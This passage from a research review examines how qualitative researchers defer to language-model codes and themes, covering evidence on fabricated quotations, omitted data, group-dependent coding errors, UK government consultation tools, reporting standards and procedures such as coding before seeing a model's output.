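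The rates below give the share of wrong answers. The figures with AI average the four ways in which participants saw suggestions. (The paper's overall averages also include the condition without AI, so they understate the effect of the suggestions.)

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Non-tutors, no AI | Non-tutors, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI was wrong | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |
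| Cases where the AI was right | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |

Wrong suggestions harmed the tutors less, but right ones also helped them less, which suggests that the tutors gave all the advice less weight. If training had made them better at telling good advice from bad, they would have rejected more of the wrong suggestions while still accepting the right ones.

Because GPT-4's suggestions were right 80% of the time, this made the tutors slightly less accurate overall than the non-tutors (72% compared with 75%), and both groups were less accurate than the suggestions alone. If both groups had kept the same error rates, the tutors would have been more accurate than the non-tutors only with a model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

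The harm such scepticism does depends on the kind of qualitative work. A coder who rejects a correct label while applying a codebook has made an error, so the tutors' behaviour would be a weakness there. In reflexive analysis it could be a strength, because an analyst who rejects a good code in favour of another good one loses little except time and has at least done some interpreting.

The tutors were also probably not experts at this task. Without AI, they were right 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the non-tutors. The tutors were much younger on average (22 compared with 39), so the groups differed in more than training. The experiment is better evidence about how people with professional training treat advice than about how skill at the task affects their judgement.

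Written explanations may weaken even this resistance. When GPT-4's label was wrong, tutors were also wrong in 66% of cases if they saw only the label, and in 75% if they also saw its reasoning. The higher rate was no longer significantly different from the non-tutors' 80%. Many coding tools attach a rationale to each code, so experienced analysts might find those suggestions harder to resist than codes listed without one.

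### Analysts who did the interviews themselves

Having years of coding experience is different from knowing a particular set of interviews. A professor with decades of practice may know the participants only through transcripts, while a doctoral student who did the interviews remembers who hesitated and which questions people avoided. That memory could help the student notice that a model's codes have left something out, even without coding every interview first.

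No study seems to have tested this directly. Xu and colleagues' team had collected the heart-failure interviews, but the senior researchers who analysed them did not review CoTI's codes. The three researchers in the Ghanaian study knew the setting, which helped Coder 3 reject the label "disengagement", but nothing indicates that they had met the interviewees. Having done the interviews could even make deference more likely in one respect, because an interviewer who came away with a strong impression may approve any code that confirms it without checking whether the transcript supports that impression.

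A research team could test whether firsthand knowledge of the interviews helps without recruiting outsiders. Two interviewers would each interview half of the participants and then review a model's codes for all of them. If firsthand knowledge helps, both should find more missing or misleading codes in their own interviews than in their colleague's. Comparing each interviewer's results across the two sets would remove most of the effect of differences in general experience. Existing experiments show that suggestions can make novices' codes more alike, though individuals vary greatly in how much they rely on them. The experiments also show that some experienced researchers overrule a model, but not that they do so often enough or in the right places. A team therefore has little reason to assume that its most senior member is the safest person to approve a model's codes, particularly if that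 person was not at the interviews.

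## What enters the findings when a model's themes pass unchallenged?

Comparisons of human and machine analyses show that a model's themes often differ from those analysts find by themselves. Approving a model's themes unread can therefore change the findings as well as reduce the analyst's understanding. Some machine themes rest on quotations that nobody said, or that a different participant said. Others leave out much of the data, or name a topic where the study needed an interpretation. The hardest errors to see are those that differ between groups of participants.

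### The "Frankenstein" study

The starkest figures on invented quotations come from Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*. They looked for health studies with a thematic analysis and its underlying data both published before ChatGPT appeared, and found five that met their criteria. In September 2024 they uploaded each dataset to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, and used a single prompt to request the whole process, from familiarisation to a report of up to 800 words. The report was to include four to eight themes, each with quotations and the number of participants behind it.

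Two researchers independently appraised each report. The team searched the data for every quotation, first whole and then in fragments, and called it fabricated if they found nothing similar. They checked the quotations in the published human analyses the same way.

| Quotations | Published analyses | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.1% | 36.0% |
| Some words changed, same message | 6.2% | 6.5% |
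| Fabricated | 14.8% | 57.5% |

These are averages across five datasets, and Copilot's results varied widely between them. All 14 of its quotations from a study of older health-care employees were genuine. The published averages imply that it gave 44 quotations for the other four datasets, of which 33 were fabricated and 8 were correct. One fabrication, for a study of health policy after Brexit, began "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue, especially for Scotland", which reads more like a line from a summary than something a person would say in an interview.

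The 14.8% for human researchers is probably too high. The team that studied older employees had released only 15 of its 54 interviews, so outsiders cannot check quotations from the other 39. Some quotations from a study of adolescent health workers in India are harder to explain, because Jowsey and colleagues had what appeared to be the full dataset and still could not find them. Jowsey and colleagues wrote to both teams, but neither replied. Even so, the human record is imperfect, and a fair comparison cannot treat every published quotation as exact.

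### Was it a fair test?

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, argues that Jowsey and colleagues tested a bad procedure. They gave Copilot an entire dataset at once, though researchers already knew that models handle large inputs poorly, and asked for every phase of thematic analysis in one prompt. They also judged the first output without trying to improve it, although analysts normally revise their first drafts.

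De Paoli then reanalysed one of the five datasets, interviews with 12 parents who had traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who worked with such parents. Seven of the eight quotations Copilot had given for this dataset were fabricated, and its eight themes covered only the parents. In December 2025, De Paoli had GPT-4o code one interview at a time, merge duplicate codes by comparing lists in pairs, and only then group the codes into themes. This produced eight themes about the parents and six about the practitioners.

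The codes came with 273 quotations, and De Paoli checked 21 of them. All 21 came from the data, although GPT-4o had shortened four without marking the cut. In Jowsey and colleagues' terms, that would be about 17 correct, four modified and none fabricated. But the sample is small, and if 13% of the quotations were fabricated, a random sample of 21 would still have about a one in twenty chance of containing none.

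De Paoli also changed both the model and the procedure, so it is unclear from the new analysis which change helped more. Running GPT-4o with the original single prompt would have separated the two effects. The evidence on themes is weaker than the evidence on quotations because De Paoli, working alone, matched the model's themes to the original human themes mostly by their labels. Nine of the 11 human themes had some counterpart in the first round, though a few of the matches were loose. De Paoli concedes that the human analysis was probably better.

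The objections refute any general claim that language models cannot do thematic analysis, and Jowsey and colleagues themselves warned that other models or better prompts might do better. But the 57.5% figure is still relevant to overreliance, because an analyst who uploads everything, asks for finished themes and pastes them into a report is using the procedure that De Paoli criticises.

### How often do newer models invent quotations?

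The strongest models of 2026 rarely misquote their sources when the task calls for exact quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models support clinical claims with verbatim quotations and checked each quotation against its source.

| Model | Quotations that matched the source |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 681 of 682 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,048 of 1,065 (98%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 918 of 960 (96%) |
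| GPT-4.1 mini | 295 of 450 (66%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 225 of 783 (29%) |

A quotation can fail an exact check without being invented. *VetScore* (2026), a test on veterinary questions, found exact matches for 80% of GPT-5.4's excerpts, and for 93% after allowing for ellipses. The researchers examined 100 unmatched excerpts by hand. Thirty-seven differed only in formatting, 44 were faithful paraphrases, and 19 contained something fabricated.

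Neither test used interviews, where people break off and repeat themselves, which may lead a model to tidy their words. The results still agree with Choudhuri and colleagues' check of quotations from discussion threads. For some tasks, the improvement also appears in ordinary research practice. In *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026), the researchers asked a model for specified information from group discussions, not for themes, with a supporting quotation for each item. They compared its output with an independent human analysis for two of the five groups, found that the analyses largely overlapped, and used the model for the other three.

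Confidentiality rules often restrict which models researchers can use, sometimes ruling out the strongest. Jowsey and colleagues used Copilot partly because the archive that held their data allowed only closed systems. Vikan, Aryan and colleagues (2025), in *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, ran a small model, Mistral-7B, on their own computer to protect an interview with a Norwegian operating-room nurse. When they requested direct quotations, the model invented some and supplied page and line numbers for them. Teams with the most sensitive interviews may therefore still be using models that invent quotations.

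A genuine quotation can also be attributed to the wrong speaker. In *Human vs. AI*, Ayik, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared four tools with an existing human analysis of data from 25 teachers. According to a summary by MAXQDA, which sells one of the tools and counts the study's lead author among its trainers, no tool invented content, but ChatGPT-4o treated one teacher's repeated mentions of a project as codes from several participants. A reader would conclude that the project mattered to many teachers, and searching the data for the quotations would not reveal the error, because each quotation is real.

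### What the themes leave out

In the "Frankenstein" study, Copilot took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of each dataset, although some datasets ran to more than 150 pages. The prompt asked how many participants supported each theme, but Copilot never gave a number. A reader of the finished report would have had no reason to suspect that it left out most participants.

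Vikan and colleagues found that even for a ten-page interview, Mistral-7B's summaries left out the nurse's emphasis on relationships, trust and the well-being of staff. Asking for 300 words instead of 150 mostly produced repetition. Part of the cause may be that the software around the model used retrieval, which selects passages for the model to read, so the model may not have received the whole interview each time. Vikan and colleagues advise researchers to get technical help to make sure that it does.

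A model's counts can be unreliable too. Dhanoa, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of Qualitative Data*, had Copilot analyse 23 interviews about assessment in medical training. When they repeated the same prompt on the same data, Copilot changed both the number of participants it listed behind a theme and which participants it listed. A team that ran the prompt once would have reported whichever count it got.

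Similar totals do not prove similar coverage. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), GPT-5.2 applied three codes from a published study of data curation. It found passages about consent in 15 interviews, the same number as the original study, and the totals for the other two codes differed by one. But the original researchers had 30 interviews and the model had 23, so it found passages about consent in 65% of its interviews, compared with 50% of theirs. The seven missing interviews may have contained few such passages, or GPT-5.2 may have applied the code more freely or found passages that people had overlooked.

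People do overlook passages too. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* reports that the researchers corrected some of their own labels after examining the model's errors. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, disagreements between the model and the coders rose modestly over the last fifth of the documents, which suggests that the coders had tired or drifted. People also neglect the end of the data, though less than Copilot did.

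There is little evidence on whether current models cover a whole set of interviews evenly. They can take in far more text at once than the models of 2024. In Choudhuri and colleagues' study, independent coders found nothing that the models had missed, whereas the older model in Choi and colleagues' experiment missed several topics. The two studies used different materials and procedures, so their results suggest progress but don't measure it.

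### Description where the study needed interpretation

De Paoli's reanalysis of data from parents shows what a study can lose when its themes are accurate but descriptive. The original researchers had a subtheme called "façade", within a theme on the effects of mental health difficulties. GPT-4o's nearest theme was "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies", from which a support service would learn that parents cope in various ways. "Façade" implies that a parent who appears to be managing may be keeping up a front, which gives the service a reason to ask again.

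Mistral-7B did worse in Vikan and colleagues' tests. Many of its codes were single words such as "anesthesia" and "surgeon", and it misunderstood a sentence the nurse meant ironically. The human analysis of the same material had produced "authoritarian attitudes as a barrier". Vikan and colleagues found some of the model's suggestions useful for discussion, including "speaking up", but these appeared at random. They concluded that the model saved no time. Their results are good evidence against using a small 2023 model for reflexive analysis in Norwegian, but they support few conclusions about the models most researchers can now open in a browser.

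In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their data came from 31 disabled university students who had talked with a robot and a voice assistant about support at university. A researcher with expertise in disability had already analysed the interviews. Claude was then given a description of the study and its participants, and worked through the same six phases.

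Markelius and colleagues measured how closely Claude's grouping of the passages matched the researcher's. They used adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. The score for themes was 0.23, so the groupings were related but far from identical. None of Claude's five themes was about power, and the passages that the researcher had placed under "power dynamics" were spread almost evenly over three of them.

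One student worried that robots might carry "sexism, racism, and ableism". The researcher coded this as "Concern over ableism and other biases", while Claude coded it as "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". Claude's code is true, but a search for ableism in its codes would miss this student, even though the study was about disabled people. This pair of codes also had the highest cosine similarity of all, 0.64, so a team that used such a score to find problems would have checked it last.

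The wider conclusion, that Claude's departures from the human codes were systematic and put vulnerable participants at risk, needs more support. One of the paper's authors rated Claude's codes for six passages, knew which codes were Claude's, and did not rate the human codes. Some of the ratings are debatable. In one passage, a student described preparing a question carefully because the robot seemed lifelike, but the robot cut the student off. The human code was "Lifelike" and Claude's was "Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking". The rater judged Claude's code poorly grounded in the passage, though a robot designer would probably learn more from it than from the human code.

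Nearly all of these comparisons are also limited by their use of a single human analysis. Ayik and colleagues' human analysis had six themes. MAXQDA's tool matched three of them exactly and the other three tools matched one each, with partial matches for the rest. Without a second human team, nobody can tell whether three exact matches out of six is a poor result or what two careful analysts would achieve.

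### When the model's version was better, or too interpretive

Blind comparisons avoid some of these problems. In the comparison by Martinez Montes and colleagues, four evaluators chose the model's codes more often than the human ones, but they did not agree very closely. One chose the model's codes for 20 of 23 passages and another for 10 of 24. A majority favoured the model's codes for 12 of the 24 passages, including every passage on which all four agreed, and the human codes for six. The evaluators split evenly on the other six.

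The evaluators then scored a second set of the model's codes from 1 to 4. The lowest average, 2.59, was for balancing explicit and latent meaning. The prompt had told the model to code semantically, so the low score partly reflects its instructions and doesn't simply confirm the common complaint that models only describe. Evaluators also praised the model's grasp of metaphor. The highest average, 3.21, was for the explanations of the codes, and some evaluators warned that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better than it was.

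The themes varied just as much. Evaluators gave high scores to "The Team as a Protective Sanctuary", which has the central idea that Braun and Clarke ask of a theme. They gave low scores to "Supportive Organizational Infrastructure and Leadership", which is closer to a heading and overlapped with another theme. The same sequence of models, all from 2025, produced both. It had also ranked the first theme highest and the second lowest, so its ranking would have helped a reviewer.

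Dhanoa and colleagues had the opposite complaint, that Copilot interpreted too much. In their own analysis, they had recorded an emotion only when a participant named one. Copilot inferred dissatisfaction from a remark that an app was "so difficult to use". It also listed the difficulty itself as a negative emotion, which is a category error. Inferring dissatisfaction is easier to defend, because the prompt had mentioned reflexive thematic analysis, which welcomes interpretation. But when the researchers asked for other approaches, such as grounded theory, the output hardly changed.

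A general rule that models describe and people interpret therefore does not fit the evidence. Whether a model can interpret in any deeper sense is a separate dispute. The practical risk for an analyst reviewing themes is that the model reads the data more or less deeply than the study called for, and that nobody notices because the themes are plausible.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

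Researchers often code interviews to compare groups. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that both random and systematic errors can distort these comparisons, even when accuracy is high. Random errors vary unpredictably from passage to passage, while systematic errors push the labels in a particular direction, for example when a model misreads one group's way of speaking.

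In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) showed this using interviews with Rohingya refugees and local residents in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. Ashwin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 apply 19 of the sociologists' codes to English machine translations, giving the models a definition and four worked examples for each code.

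GPT-3.5 made the same decision as the sociologists 91% of the time, but many of the codes were rare, which makes high agreement easy to reach. If a code fits only 5% of answers, a model that never applies it is right 95% of the time. GPT-3.5's average F1 was 0.41. It also applied some codes far too often. Secular aspirations were 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding and about three times as common in GPT-3.5's.

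The errors on many codes were also related to participants' characteristics, such as refugee status, sex or education. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children more often than local residents did. GPT-3.5's coding did not show this difference and instead suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons, a pattern the sociologists' coding did not support.

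Suppose researchers interview 100 refugee parents and 100 local parents, and a model codes each parent for low educational ambitions.

| | Refugees | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Parents with low ambitions, according to experts | 20 | 10 |
| Cases the model misses | 10 | 0 |
| Cases the model adds wrongly | 0 | 10 |
| Parents with low ambitions, according to the model | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

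The model is 90% accurate for both groups and reverses the finding. Suppose a worse model misses half of the true cases and wrongly adds a tenth of the others in both groups. It would count 18 refugees and 14 residents. It is only 84% accurate and understates the difference, but it gets the direction right.

Ashwin and colleagues recommend training a small classifier on the experts' codes instead. Theirs, developed in earlier work, was 97% accurate, and its errors were related to participants' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes. The models they compared it with are now obsolete, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current model would make such errors. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the same interviews with a current model.

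Later studies leave the question open. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* concludes that the models it tested were biased against African American English and against firearm violence survivors' accounts of their trauma. It points to guardrails, the training and filters that keep a model away from harmful content, as a cause. If a model avoids violent passages, the people who suffered most may contribute least to the themes. But the study used a low-cost automated pipeline, and its results varied a good deal with small changes in data processing.

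*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found no such pattern. Across three datasets, a model's error rate was roughly the same for every demographic group, and none of 21 tests showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. However, the groups were made up of the people whose labels the model had to match, not the people who wrote or spoke the text. Equal error rates also do not rule out the problem, because the model can err in opposite directions for different groups, as in the invented example.

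Running a model again may not reveal these errors, because a model that misreads a group of speakers will probably misread them the same way next time. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, four models from a set that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 coded the same material twice. Kappa between the two runs ranged from 0.87 to 0.995, higher than agreement between the human coders.

### What a reviewer could catch without rereading

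| Fault | In newer models | Check that needs no rereading |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotations | Rare in the strongest, common in some small ones | Search the transcripts for each quotation |
| Wrong speaker or wrong count | Little recent evidence | Compare each quotation with the speaker label in the transcript |
| Neglected interviews | Probably less common | Count the quotations from each participant |
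| Topic summaries | Varies with the model and prompt | Read the theme's name and definition |
| Errors that depend on the speaker | Unknown | None that is reliable |

Progress has been clearest on quotation errors, which were already the easiest fault to catch. This could make reviewers overconfident, since they may mistake verified quotations for a verified analysis. In the hypothetical study of dementia carers, the quotation supporting the code "not wanting to burden the nurse" would pass every check, but the code would still miss why the daughter kept quiet.

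Some checks reveal a problem without showing how to correct it. A reviewer who counts quotations may find that nine participants are never quoted, but has to read their interviews to learn what they said. A reviewer can recognise "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies" as a topic summary in seconds, but could not arrive at "façade" without the transcripts. The loss of "ableism" is easier to repair, provided that the tool shows the student's words beside the code and the reviewer reads them.

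Errors that depend on who is speaking can survive even a perfect review of everything the model coded. In the example of the 200 parents, a reviewer who checked all 30 cases the model had labelled would correctly remove the ten mistakes among the residents. This would leave ten refugees and ten residents, hiding the real difference between the groups. The ten missing refugees are among the 90 whose answers the model left unlabelled, and the reviewer would have had no reason to open those.

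## How common is default acceptance in published research, and could a reader detect it?

Nobody appears to have measured how often published findings rest on codes or themes that researchers accepted from a model by default. Readers can seldom tell whether this happened in a particular paper, because "a researcher checked the output" can describe weeks of rereading or a glance down a list. The most detailed counts of the changes people make to model output come from UK government departments, which use models to sort replies to public consultations.

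### What the 97% figure counts

*The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2020 and May 2025. Researchers used a model to help with coding in 43 of the studies and to identify themes in 41, and some did both. According to the abstract, 97% of the studies "incorporated human verification of AI outputs".

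The review's tables support a weaker claim. The only count that matches 97% is 73 studies out of 75. It comes from a row labelled "human oversight necessity" in a table of ethical topics. A paper could qualify for that row by saying that people should check a model's output, whether or not its authors did so. The count is also doubtful, because the same table lists four studies with no ethical discussion, which leaves at most 71 that could have raised the topic, and the row cites only 46.

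None of the tables shows how many codes researchers changed, who changed them, or whether those people had read the data first. The review could hardly have included these details if the papers did not report them.

Many of the studies were also unlike ordinary research projects, because in 45 of them one purpose was to compare a model with human coders. *How Large Language Models Are Reported in Qualitative Research*, a conference abstract, likewise describes validation as comparing the model's output with human coding. Researchers testing a model have more reason to look for its mistakes than a doctoral student with 30 interviews and a deadline, so even a reliable count from these papers would not show how often such a student accepts a model's codes by default.

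Agreement between models and human coders ranged from 36% to 99%. Kempny and colleagues attribute this variation partly to the difficulty of the task. In one Japanese study they cite, agreement was over 80% for descriptive themes such as "personal experience" but about 30% for themes that needed cultural interpretation, such as "fate". Readers can infer little from the range about how carefully people checked, because seeing a model's codes first raises agreement by itself.

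The review could include only papers that disclosed using a model. It therefore excludes researchers who put a model's themes into a paper without mentioning it, and they may have checked those themes least.

### Two statements of oversight

Two teams could both truthfully write, "All AI-generated codes were reviewed by the research team," after very different reviews. Suppose each team gets 200 codes from a model. In the first team, the interviewers code five transcripts themselves, then compare the model's codes with the full transcripts and replace 60. In the second, a research assistant who has never seen the interviews reads the list of codes in an afternoon and rewords four.

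A reader could not tell the teams apart by the number of changes alone, because the first team might also have changed only four codes if its model had been better. The reader needs to know what the reviewers had read and whether they had formed their own interpretation to compare with the model's.

*Impact of Community-Oriented Medical Education on Medical Students' Perceptions* (Shikino, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account. The study compared written reflections by 20 Japanese students who took a course on community health care with reflections by 20 who took a revised version a year later. One researcher coded all the reflections and agreed the codes with two colleagues. The team also had ChatGPT 5 propose clusters of codes, alternative labels, and cases that did not fit the preliminary themes.

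One sentence in the paper says, in effect, that team members critically reviewed, refined, and confirmed the output. On its own, that sentence would be as vague as the invented statement.

But the paper adds that the team treated the suggestions as hypotheses, checked each one against the data, and recorded whether they had adopted, refined or rejected it. A reader therefore knows that at least one person had read everything and that the team had human codes to compare with the model's suggestions.

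The methods section gives no totals for the three outcomes, so the team may have rejected half of the suggestions or only one. The totals would be useful because the results include a comparison of code counts between two groups of students. Codes about caring rose from 30 in the first group to 58 in the second, and codes in the "human dimension" category rose from 16 to 57. Nothing indicates that ChatGPT caused the increase, but a reader cannot check whether the team adopted more of its suggestions for the second group. The team had not systematically kept its prompts and ChatGPT's replies from earlier rounds, and published examples instead.

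### What researchers say they delegate

Surveys show that some researchers use models for coding, but not how closely they check the results. *Voices of Researchers* (2025) surveyed 214 researchers who had published qualitative work, using open-ended questions, between April and September 2024. When asked which tools they used, respondents mentioned chatbots and similar assistants 98 times, including ChatGPT 66 times, and qualitative analysis software with AI features 26 times. Eighty-two respondents, or 38%, said that they used no such tools or did not know of any.

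Survey respondents described their coding in different ways. One researcher generated codes from transcripts and compared them with "my independent coding", which is a parallel workflow. Another team used AI to establish thematic clusters, and the quoted answer mentions no separate human analysis. Several respondents stressed double-checking results. The survey did not measure how many people followed each practice, and its sample was not designed to represent all qualitative researchers. Its figures on use are more than two years old.

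Kirsten and colleagues asked 15 interviewees what they would be willing to delegate to AI. Almost all were open to using it, though most set conditions or wanted to keep full control. Several would hand over repetitive work, such as organising raw data or annotating thousands of survey responses, and some wanted a model to suggest patterns they might have missed. The interviewees were reluctant to lose direct contact with the data. One said of coding, "I think it is necessary and I would not want to give that up".

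These are intentions, and people who intend to stay in control may still defer to a tool once it has filled in the codes. The interviews also show that readers already take a lot on trust when people do all the coding. About half of those who described applying a finished codebook said that one researcher did it alone, and one interviewee relied on random checks instead of a second coder. Readers of a paper based on such work may learn little about how carefully anyone coded, but they can at least assume that someone read the passages.

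### Counts from government consultations

A government that invites comments on a proposal may receive more than 100,000 responses. The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort them. Consult drafts a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and the tool then assigns themes to every response. In the evaluations, reviewers saw each response with the tool's themes already ticked and could change the ticks.

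An early test used a language-model tool to assign themes to responses from a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Makinson and colleagues (2025) report in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* that the tool had an F1 score of 0.76 when compared with expert reviewers. The reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, and Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports a median review time of 23 seconds.

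The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger exercise, on reform of health and disability benefits. In its main phase, reviewers checked 70,738 responses and left the tool's themes unchanged for 73% of them. Many of those themes were presumably right, so 73% is not a rate of default acceptance. Reviewers changed the themes for the other 27%, so they were not approving everything.

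Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. In interview coding, reviewers can easily overlook what a model has missed, but here the missing themes were on a list with empty boxes beside them. Reviewers could also choose "none of the above" when a response raised something not on the list, and did so for 4.5% of responses.

The median review took 19 seconds. Responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which most people can read in about eight seconds. That leaves enough time to check a simple comment against a list of themes, but not much to think about an ambiguous one. Reviewers spent longer on longer responses.

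The Incubator for AI also had two people review each of 17,000 responses, and the two chose identical themes for 65% of them. It concluded that the tool performs at least as well as a human process, because reviewers agreed with the tool more often than with each other. But both reviewers had started from the tool's themes, so the exercise included no comparison with people working unassisted.

This comparison can also favour the tool because the reviewers start from its draft. Suppose two reviewers each change the draft coding of a random fifth of the responses and never make the same change. Each agrees with the tool on 80% of responses, but they agree with each other on only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). The tool would have the higher agreement rate even if its draft were poor. It would lose this advantage if reviewers mostly made the same corrections.

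### When reviewers have not seen the model's answer

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of a draft. The department tested the tool, which runs on Google's Gemini models, in two ways. In the blind test, people had analysed the responses without seeing the tool's output. In live use, staff read a sample of responses and corrected the tool's output.

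| | Blind test | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's main themes that the tool had found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Kappa for assigning themes to responses | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The department acknowledges that anchoring may have affected the live results. But the gap does not measure anchoring, because the two tests used different questions and the department improved the tool between some of the exercises. The gap was smaller for the one consultation in both tests, on national transport strategy. In that consultation, the tool found an average of 75% of people's themes on three questions in the blind test and 84% across 19 questions in live use.

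In two of the four live exercises, covering 12 questions, reviewers added no main themes. In the blind test, the tool had missed at least 15% of the themes that people identified for every question. The department thinks better models and methods probably explain the stronger live results. They may, but reviewers who start from a ready-made list may also think of less to add. If someone had drawn up a separate list of themes for even a few of the 12 questions, the department could have begun to distinguish these explanations.

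Two small samples of 50 responses show the same pattern. On a question from the blind test, kappa was 0.77 between two researchers but 0.60 between the tool and a researcher. On a question to residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, staff had corrected the tool's output, and kappa was 0.75 between researchers but 0.92 between the tool and a researcher. Anchoring would produce this reversal, but so could a difference between the questions. On eight other blind questions, which crowdworkers coded, the tool agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other.

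All of these counts cover short comments and a fixed list of themes, so they are weak evidence about interpretive work on interviews. Companies that interview customers about their products may use models in similar ways, but no comparable counts from commercial user research appear to be public.

Government counts may also become rarer. The Department for Transport now treats a formal check of how its tool assigns themes as optional and prefers staff to spend the time on the list of themes. *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations, inspecting the themes and the sorting through a dashboard instead of reviewing every response. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains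 of around 90% from a similar tool in five planning authorities. If that figure refers to staff time, about a tenth of the original time remains for all the work, including checks.

Checking individual responses may be a poor use of staff time if Consult is accurate enough. But when Nesta, a British innovation charity, discussed the tool with 144 members of the public, most were comfortable with it, partly because people oversee it.

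### What a paper would have to report

Many health researchers follow COREQ, a 32-item checklist from 2007 for reporting interviews and focus groups. Fehring, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, point out that the only item that applies to language models is the one for reporting what software was used to manage the data. They are developing an extension called COREQ+LLM. They planned to draft items from the scoping review, keep those that more than 75% of an expert panel supported, test the checklist with researchers, and publish it in December 2025.

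The final checklist does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Kempny and colleagues, some of whom are on the same team, still called it a proposed extension in June. A conference abstract, *COREQ+LLM*, describes a panel of 141 experts and an "emerging guideline" whose topics include the role and qualifications of the people who operate the model.

Of the 75 studies in the scoping review, 56 gave no model settings and 10 gave no details of their prompts. Better technical reporting would help, but a paper can include every prompt and setting without showing whether anyone read the interviews. Kempny and colleagues also want researchers to document how they integrated a model's output into the analysis, which is more directly relevant to reliance. They acknowledge the criticism that checklists encourage box-ticking. If a checklist item required researchers to report only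 whether people had reviewed the output, they could answer with the same vague sentence as before.

To judge reliance, a reader would need at least the following:

| What the paper reports | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| How much of the data each analyst read and coded before seeing the model's output | Whether they had a reading of their own to compare |
| Who reviewed the output, and whether they had done the interviews | What they could have noticed |
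| Whether reviewers saw full transcripts or only quotations | Whether they could have found missing codes |
| How many suggestions the model made, and how many each reviewer kept, reworded, replaced or rejected | How much people changed |
| How many codes or themes people added | Whether they looked beyond the model's list |
| Examples of rejected suggestions, with reasons | How closely they read |
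| A sample coded without suggestions | Whether the suggestions changed people's decisions |
| The model, its version and the prompts | What the reviewers were responding to |

The sample coded without suggestions makes the other counts much easier to interpret. Suppose analysts applying a codebook kept 90% of a model's labels. If they chose 85% of the model's labels on a random sample of passages without seeing them, most of that acceptance was probably genuine agreement. If they chose only 40%, the suggestions changed many of their decisions, and a reader would want to see the reasons.

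Counts are less useful for reflexive thematic analysis, where analysts do not expect to match anyone else's codes. A reader would learn more from a worked example that shows the analyst's early interpretation, the model's alternative, and the passages that led the analyst to keep or abandon their own.

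## Which procedures and tools keep the analyst's judgement active?

Analysts defer to models for several reasons, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. For instance, coding the interviews before seeing the model's codes reduces anchoring, but it does not make those codes easier to check. Researchers have tested some safeguards in experiments and only recommended others. Even the experiments mostly measured speed, satisfaction or agreement, which can all improve while people think less about the data.

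### Coding before seeing the model's codes

Analysts who code the data before seeing the model's codes avoid anchoring on them at the start and have their own list to check the model's against. DeRegnaucourt and colleagues compared a human list with one from GPT-4o. Three medical students coded a one-hour focus group about a tool for practising clinical cases, first independently and then together, and agreed on 49 codes. GPT-4o separately produced 137 codes for the same transcript. Two of the three students judged that 43 of these matched a human code, 36 were reasonable alternatives, and 58 were illogical or had no support in the text. GPT-4o's list had no counterpart for 21 of the 49 human codes, including most of those about the clinical skills that students had practised. A team that started from GPT-4o's list would have had to think of those 21 codes unprompted.

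GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its 58 bad codes are weak evidence about current models. The comparison also points to a drawback of coding before seeing the model's output. The two students had just argued their way to 49 codes of their own, which may have made them quick to dismiss the model's alternatives.

Forming an answer before seeing the model's also protects people less than one might expect. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for managing diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. They abandoned 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%) when the suggestion was wrong, but only 62 of 1,193 (5%) when it was right. An analyst who has spent an hour on a transcript and written a memo has better grounds for keeping an interpretation than someone who has just picked a meal, but no experiment seems to have tested whether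 that helps.

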